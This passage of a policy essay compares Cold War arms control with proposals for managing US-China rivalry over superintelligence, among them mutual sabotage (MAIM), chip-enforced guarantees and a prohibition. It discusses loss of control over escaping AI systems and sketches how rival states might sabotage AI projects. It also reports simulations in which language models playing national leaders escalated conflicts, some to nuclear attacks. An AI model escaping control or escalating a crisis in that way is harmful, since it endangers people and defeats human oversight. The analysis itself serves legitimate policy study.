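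The last draft put more emphasis on dialogue, transparency, crisis communications and preventing miscalculation. Schelling would have approved of most of these measures, and in the draft they replaced more specific promises to disarm. The idea that arms control displaces disarmament fits the negotiations of 2026 better than those of 1961. Still, other countries managed to keep a call for the nuclear powers to ratify the ban on all nuclear tests, despite American attempts to remove it.

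The leaders of the nuclear powers also seem to be dropping language about abolition. In a 2022 joint statement, the five governments still called a world without nuclear weapons their ultimate goal. The Arms Control Association contrasts that statement with the weaker wording of the Shenzhen declaration.

Many other governments had lost patience well before this. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said after the 2026 conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the NPT if they themselves did not.

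### Why stockpiles fell

The best evidence against the critics' claim that arms control made nuclear weapons permanent is that governments have got rid of most of them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world total fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a drop of 83 percent.

It is less clear how much of this reduction came from arms control. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of it happened in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent agreements. No treaty between the United States and Russia has required either country to destroy its warheads. The 1987 treaty eliminated missiles but let both countries keep the nuclear explosives from them, and the START treaties limited deployed forces.

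Some of the largest cuts were made without a treaty. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled Soviet weapons, President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for negotiations, that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships, and destroy many of them. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. According to American government figures, the country's usable stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994, before START had come into force.

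This was very close to what Fromm had proposed, and Brennan would have counted it as arms control. Anyone who credits disarmament for the cuts and blames arms control for the remaining weapons has to explain why these steps count only as disarmament.

Treaties probably helped even where they did not require cuts. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START two months earlier, so each knew roughly what long-range forces the other would keep. By then American and Soviet officials had spent two decades counting each other's missiles and discussing suspected violations. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from Russian weapons for power stations, and over the next twenty years the deal disposed of enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. It is hard to imagine such a deal between governments that had never worked together to manage their rivalry.

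These habits of cooperation existed in the early 1980s too, when stockpiles were still growing. As Jervis argued, the main change between then and 1991 was political. The fairest conclusion is that the end of the Cold War made both governments willing to cut their arsenals, and that arms control made the cuts easier to carry out and trust.

Egeland (2020), in *Who stole disarmament?*, warns against nostalgia for this period. He argues that when the Cold War ended, governments found a new justification for nuclear weapons, as insurance against an uncertain future, rather than moving toward abolition. The present American arsenal gives his argument some support, since more than half of the roughly 3,700 warheads available to the military are in reserve rather than deployed.

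Countries have also stopped reducing the number of warheads available for use, which is the number that matters most. It has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total to start rising too in the coming years, because dismantlement is slowing while countries deploy new weapons faster.

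### From fewer weapons to none

The fall in warhead numbers since 1986 shows that governments can make very large cuts while relying on deterrence, but not that they can continue to zero. The last few hundred warheads would be much harder to give up, because another country might have hidden some of its own. At about that level, the theory that supports large reductions becomes an argument against further ones. Neither the United States nor Russia has come close to having so few.

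Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996, under commitments that included a protocol to START. Arms control helped these three countries disarm completely, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has done little to encourage other countries to do the same.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its government dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. South Africa faced no nuclear-armed rival in its region, so it did not have to negotiate matching cuts with anyone. International inspectors checked the work afterwards.

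## Proposals to stabilise rivalry over AI on the nuclear model

South Africa gave up bombs it had already built, but governments that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) most fear a system that does not exist yet. That system is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one country had it, that country might invent new weapons faster than others could respond, and any country that built it carelessly might lose control of it.

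Some writers want governments to prohibit superintelligence, which would be the counterpart of disarmament. Others expect the United States and China to keep competing and want to make the competition less dangerous. They have borrowed heavily from the strategists of 1960, so a good test of their proposals is to ask what Schelling's generation asked about missiles: what each side holds hostage, who gains by moving first, and whether either side can see that the other is holding back.

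### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. They expect governments to sabotage any project that threatens them, and think this prospect will discourage anyone from starting such a project. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it is already the default between the great powers.

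Proponents base their confidence on how easy it is to damage an AI project. Developers train the most advanced systems on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. A government could begin by reading a rival laboratory's messages, then pay an employee to corrupt the training data, or make the chips fail more often than usual. The victim might not notice the sabotage, because training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons. If this failed, the government could openly use hackers to attack the cooling system or a nearby power station, or destroy the data centre with missiles. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

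The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into a year. They think anyone who tried this at full speed would probably lose control of the result, so a rival would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed.

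For the threat to work, governments must be able to tell a data centre running a recursion from one that merely runs a chatbot. At first they would rely on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would then persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a harmless site by mistake. Eventually an AI inspector might examine the code on site and, to protect secrets, report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent.

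### A threat to the project

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but its threat is much closer to nuclear counterforce than to an exchange of hostages. Killing Schelling's hostages would have brought neither side any military advantage. A data centre that is running a recursion is itself the danger, so destroying it makes the attacker safer, just as destroying a missile in its silo does.

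Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it does not depend on retaliation. That is fair, but it also means that Schelling's argument for the stability of secure retaliatory forces does not apply to MAIM.

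Several of his conclusions are reversed for AI. Hiding a missile submarine makes a nuclear crisis safer because the submarine can wait and retaliate, but hiding an AI project makes a crisis more dangerous because rivals' main protection is being able to find it. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, whereas an agreement against fortifying data centres would expose the dangerous machines, and building the data centres in remote places would protect people. This is a moral advantage over the nuclear arrangement, but it makes an early attack more attractive.

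Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's new data centre is for a recursion, which would succeed unless someone stopped it. Being dominated would do the government 100 units of harm. Attacking the site would do it 20, mainly through the rival's response, and would work 90 percent of the time. An attack now would leave a 3 percent chance of being dominated, so its expected harm is 20 plus 3, or 23. The government could instead wait a year to learn what the site is for.

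| What happens during the year | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The government learns the site's purpose, and an attack would still work 90% of the time | 23 | 9 |
| The government learns the purpose, but the rival has fortified the site and an attack would work only 40% of the time | 23 | 24 |
| The government never learns the purpose and never attacks | 23 | 30 |

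If the site stays visible and vulnerable, the government does much better to wait than to attack. If the rival fortifies the site or hides its purpose, attacking at once is slightly better, even though the site is probably harmless. Fortifying it would also give an enemy plenty of time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

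AI rivalry does discourage a first strike in one respect, because the country attacked could still retaliate. Destroying a missile silo destroys the weapon its owner would use to retaliate, but a country's hackers and missiles are not all in its data centres. If China wrecked an American AI project, the United States could still wreck a Chinese one, so a government with a valuable project of its own has something to lose by striking first.

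This restraint works only if the victim can tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, since the risk of sabotage from any source may deter a developer. That is true of the developer, but an anonymous saboteur has little to fear. The restraint also does not apply to a country with little AI to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best systems.

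Another drawback of keeping projects vulnerable is that foreign hackers who can sabotage a laboratory can also steal from it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to stop well-financed terrorists, but not the most determined efforts of the most capable states. A state that steals a rival's system may feel less need to attack, since it is no longer far behind. But two governments would then have a dangerous system, and one of them would not have had to learn how to build it safely.

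### Detecting a recursion in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI, checked the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and concluded that the trigger was the weakest part. By the time AI systems can do research unaided, a rival may have very little time left to react. Different AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a system designed to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research as well. Developers often cannot predict what their own systems will be able to do, and foreign spies would find it harder still.

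A government could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI systems already help researchers, and their share of the work can keep growing until people contribute almost nothing. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes a related comparison with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise the event that calls for a response.

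Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably".

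These examples show that a vague threat can deter. However, a government knows when its power grid has failed, and a court usually hears a case after the harm has been done. MAIM requires a government to recognise an activity inside another country before that activity causes harm. Vagueness is more dangerous under MAIM because the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened.

MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because both governments can already spy on each other, and an imprecise threat might win limited access, which would make later threats more precise. But the most dangerous period would come first, while each side was still guessing when to carry out its threat.

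*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the same worry. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it warns that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too soon. They reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack even if no theory recommended it. But they also recommend that governments develop more ways to attack AI projects and avoid making the projects harder to attack. Unless inspections begin at about the same time, that advice could make a mistaken attack more likely.

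### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a country threatened with sabotage loses its AI project either way, by giving it up or by having it sabotaged. If the two losses are about the same, the country might as well go ahead with the project.

A government that values superintelligence at 100 times the project's cost will come out ahead on average unless sabotage works more than 99 percent of the time. Few forms of sabotage are that reliable. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of AI war games, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

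Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose a safer method if it knew that a recursion was especially likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would have clear evidence of its intentions.

These are reasonable claims about slowing a project, which may be very useful, but they do not show that sabotage alone would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. To prevent that, a government would probably have to threaten something its rival valued more than the project. MIRI fears that MAIM would therefore drift from denying success to inflicting punishment, with attacks on other parts of the economy and perhaps general war. MAIM would then involve real hostages, and the remote location of the data centres would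 no longer keep the population out of danger.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how the confrontation would turn out if the United States were ahead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China would mount attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down in response to such attacks. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

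The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. American developers might then carry on in better-protected sites, so war would not necessarily follow. The estimates are only one analyst's judgement, but they put the odds that MAIM would end in restraint at about three to two once serious attacks have begun. Delaney also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might not believe the threat until it was too late to avoid a crisis.

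### Guarantees built into chips

Governments would have less reason to attack if they could prove to each other what their chips were doing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would record what the chip had done and could report, for example, how much computing went into training a system. It could also block any computation that broke agreed rules.

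The simplest way to protect the balance of power would be to limit the size of AI systems, the amount of data they learn from, or the total computation used to train them. Such limits are relatively easy to check, but they would not keep two countries equal. If both observe the same limit, but one triples the efficiency of its methods every year while the other doubles it, after three years the first will get more than three times as much out of the same computation. Limits on what the systems can do would avoid this problem, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the abilities of a system whose developer wants to conceal them.

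Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring the leading country to share access to its best systems, or moving all advanced development into a joint international project. Alternatively, the leading country might keep its lead but promise not to use it against others, for example by agreeing not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. The leader would prefer this option, but countries that were behind might not. By the time somebody discovered an unforeseen way to neutralise their missiles, they would be too weak to insist on new terms. They would do better to demand equality early, while they still had some bargaining power.

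Under an arrangement that Aarne and Petrie call a "less explosive" relative of MAIM, chips would need a licence to keep running, and two groups of countries could each withhold licences from the other. This comes much closer than MAIM to an exchange of hostages. A country that shut down its rival's chips would damage hospitals and banks along with any secret project, and could expect the rival to do the same to it. Moving first would bring little advantage as long as neither side could disable the other's ability to withhold licences. Neither side would have to bomb anything, and they could turn the chips back on if they settled the dispute. But a fault or a political quarrel could shut down much of the civilian economy.

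Two hostile countries would need to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every chip could carry a security processor from each bloc and shut down if the two processors disagreed. This closely resembles Schelling's example of business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. International staff would also oversee the factories and take apart a sample of finished devices.

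Sampling works much better against large frauds than small ones. If inspectors examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 5,000 compromised devices the chance would be over 99 percent, but with 100 it would be only about 10 percent. Sampling at this rate might detect an effort to train a powerful system in secret, which would take many chips. It would not reliably prevent theft, because one compromised device might be enough to copy a finished system.

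Rules enforced by the chips themselves would also be harder to abandon than a treaty, which a government can leave with a few months' notice. If no country could change the rules alone, a government that wanted to escape them would first have to manufacture a new supply of unrestricted chips. This would take time and might be visible, giving other countries a chance to react. But being unable to change the rules alone may also stop governments from agreeing to them, since they would have to give up direct control of machines that their economies and armed forces depend on.

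### Arms control for military AI

The proposals so far mainly concern superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, worry more about the AI that armed forces are already adopting. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that AI researchers should help lead arms control because diplomats cannot define the technical problems alone.

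They are particularly concerned about systems that help commanders make decisions. In one experiment they cite, five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated their conflicts to some extent, and most of them, in rare cases, chose violent or even nuclear attacks. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results. These experiments give governments a reason to check how such a system behaves before letting it advise anyone in a crisis, but they do not measure how likely a war is, because military staff would probably not give a chatbot that much authority.

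This is a problem of crisis stability, because a system that recommends action within seconds leaves less time to find out whether an alarm is false. Slower systems would help both sides, and neither would have to threaten the other to get them. It would be hard, however, to verify that the other side had complied. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated the SS-20, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish it from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can examine some of a system's internal workings, but cannot yet give proof that all experts would accept.

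They therefore think that it may be too early for formal limits and that governments should start with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about their military research. In at least one official step of this kind, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought rivals could recognise simple limits of this sort, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted. But neither can easily check whether the officer making the decision relies on a machine's advice.

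Fujimoto and Benz also count MAIM as a form of arms control. Schelling and Halperin define arms control as military cooperation between rivals, so only part of MAIM qualifies. Inspections, agreed warnings and a promise not to fortify data centres fit the definition, but sabotaging a data centre does not.

### What nuclear history can teach

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear history for advice about AI. Most acknowledged large differences between the two technologies. Private companies, not governments, lead the development of AI, and it has many peaceful uses. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone with a copy of a trained system can make more. AI also changes much faster than governments usually negotiate.

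Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it supplies concepts and helps governments see which policies are likely to fail. MAIM, for example, is a poor copy of mutual assured destruction, but comparing the two shows where the danger of an early attack comes from.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after they had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They do not expect a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean. Even American analysts do not currently agree on this.

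The proposals disagree most clearly over whether to protect AI from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the Cold War that each side should stay vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, but want to make the network of companies and facilities behind AI more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* presents resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

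The right lesson depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If a country could fall behind for a year or two and still defend itself, resilience would calm both sides as missile submarines did, since neither would need to attack in a hurry. But if the first superintelligence would let its owner control the world, a well-protected project would terrify everyone else. Nobody knows which is true. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before some were launched, which gives the nuclear powers a reason not to panic.

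Gavin would tell both groups to pay more attention to politics. He warns that governments' aims for AI and other new military technologies may matter more than what the technologies can do. He thinks limits on weapons contribute to peace only as part of a political understanding. The obvious test of this for the United States and China is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Delaney expects attacks on American data centres to seem much less outlandish if the two countries are already at war over the island. An agreement that kept the peace there might therefore do more for AI stability than a carefully drafted rule about recursions, just as the bargains of 1963 did more for Berlin than the design of missiles.

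His advice does not cover the danger of an AI system that nobody can control. Diplomacy can reduce the risk that one government will use AI against another, but it cannot bring such a system under control, which requires someone to understand the technology well enough to limit it.

### Buying time

Critics' charge that nuclear arms control made a temporary danger permanent applies less well to these proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff should not last for decades. They hope AI will make both countries richer and improve relations between them, after which the two could supervise a slow recursion together, accept very little risk, and share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a way to reach agreements that governments could enforce.

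This is more than most defenders of nuclear deterrence have said about how a standoff would end, but it is still closer to a hope than a plan, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how two governments that had recently been sabotaging each other would come to trust a joint project. Delaney thinks that one of them might instead try to build a superintelligence in secret, and that only good verification would make this unlikely.

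The standoff may also not last. It works as long as a dangerous project needs a data centre that a satellite can find. If better methods reduce the number of chips required, the project will eventually fit into a building that nobody would notice. Nuclear deterrence could continue for as long as both sides maintained their submarines, but this kind of deterrence would weaken as methods improved. The greater danger is then that it would fail before governments had a replacement, rather than that they would rely on it forever.

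Deterrence between states also does little about a system that its own developer cannot control. A government might prevent another government's reckless project by threatening it, but it cannot use the same threat against its own laboratories or an AI system that has already escaped. MAIM also would not stop two governments from both being reckless if each judged the other's project no worse than its own. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They would like governments to stay near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

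The best reply is that a standoff gives people time to make AI safer. The value of that time depends on how they use it. Suppose an attempt to build superintelligence today would have a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the standoff carries a 1 percent risk of war each year. If safety research goes well, it reduces the danger of the attempt by a tenth every year. The table shows the total chance of disaster, either from a war during the standoff or, if there is no war, from the attempt itself.

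| Years of standoff before the attempt | Total risk if safety research goes well | Total risk if it makes no progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 16% | 26% |
| 20 | 20% | 35% |

With these invented figures, a standoff of about eight years is worth having if the research succeeds. By twenty years, the accumulated risk of war has cancelled the benefit. If the research makes no progress, every year of waiting makes things worse, unless the governments use the time to decide not to make the attempt. Governments may also waste the time, as the superpowers did after the Interim Agreement of 1972.

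A single country probably could not get the same benefit by keeping a secret lead and slowing down near the end. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's research on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite very strict security. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader, leaving it little time for last-minute safety work. If governments want more time for that work, they will probably have to slow down together.

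### Prohibiting superintelligence

The alternative is to forbid anyone from trying to build superintelligence. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an international moratorium in *Time* and wrote that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

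Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of developing them in secret and would continue developing them itself. This is a strong objection to a moratorium without verification or enforcement, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which relies on force much as MAIM does, and against MIRI's, which would limit something easier to monitor.

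MIRI suggests restricting the factories that make advanced chips, or the number of chips in one place. An unauthorised data centre would then break the rules whatever it was doing, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. This would remove much of the uncertainty that makes an early attack tempting under MAIM. Inspectors would also catch a dangerous project long before it was finished. However, people would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI, including those from harmless projects.

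Prohibiting superintelligence would be easier than nuclear disarmament in one respect, since no government would have to give up a system it already had. Verification could be at least as hard. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, about 800 would be enough after seven years. If inspectors overlooked 10,000 chips out of ten million, the mistake would hardly matter at first, but by the seventh year a cheat would have more than twelve times as many as necessary. Governments would have to keep tightening the limits or restrict research into better methods, which is far harder to monitor than a data centre.

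Schelling's argument about small leads applies even more strongly to superintelligence. A handful of hidden bombs might not let a country rule the world, as Bollfrass pointed out, but a superintelligence might. If the prohibition broke down, every capable country would have reason to hurry to build one, and none would have much recent practice in making such systems safe.

Enforcement would be dangerous too. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons carries the same risk of war whether the attacker is defending a treaty or a balance of power. A treaty would help show that the attack had a limited purpose, and other countries might support it. But the United States and China are the countries most likely to break such a treaty, and nobody could punish either safely.

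Despite these difficulties, a prohibition, unlike any form of deterrence, does not depend on the developer being able to control the system, because none would be built. This matters more than the balance between states to anyone who thinks that the first superintelligence would probably escape, but a supervised standoff looks safer to someone who thinks that the control problem is soluble and that a rival would cheat. The two sides disagree mostly about how hard it is to control AI, which the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle.

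That history suggests where negotiations over a prohibition might stall. Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will reject any AI agreement that appears to do the same. If governments stopped development now, whichever country had the best chips and systems would keep its advantage. The country that was behind might refuse to stop until it caught up, and the leader might demand inspections before making any concessions.
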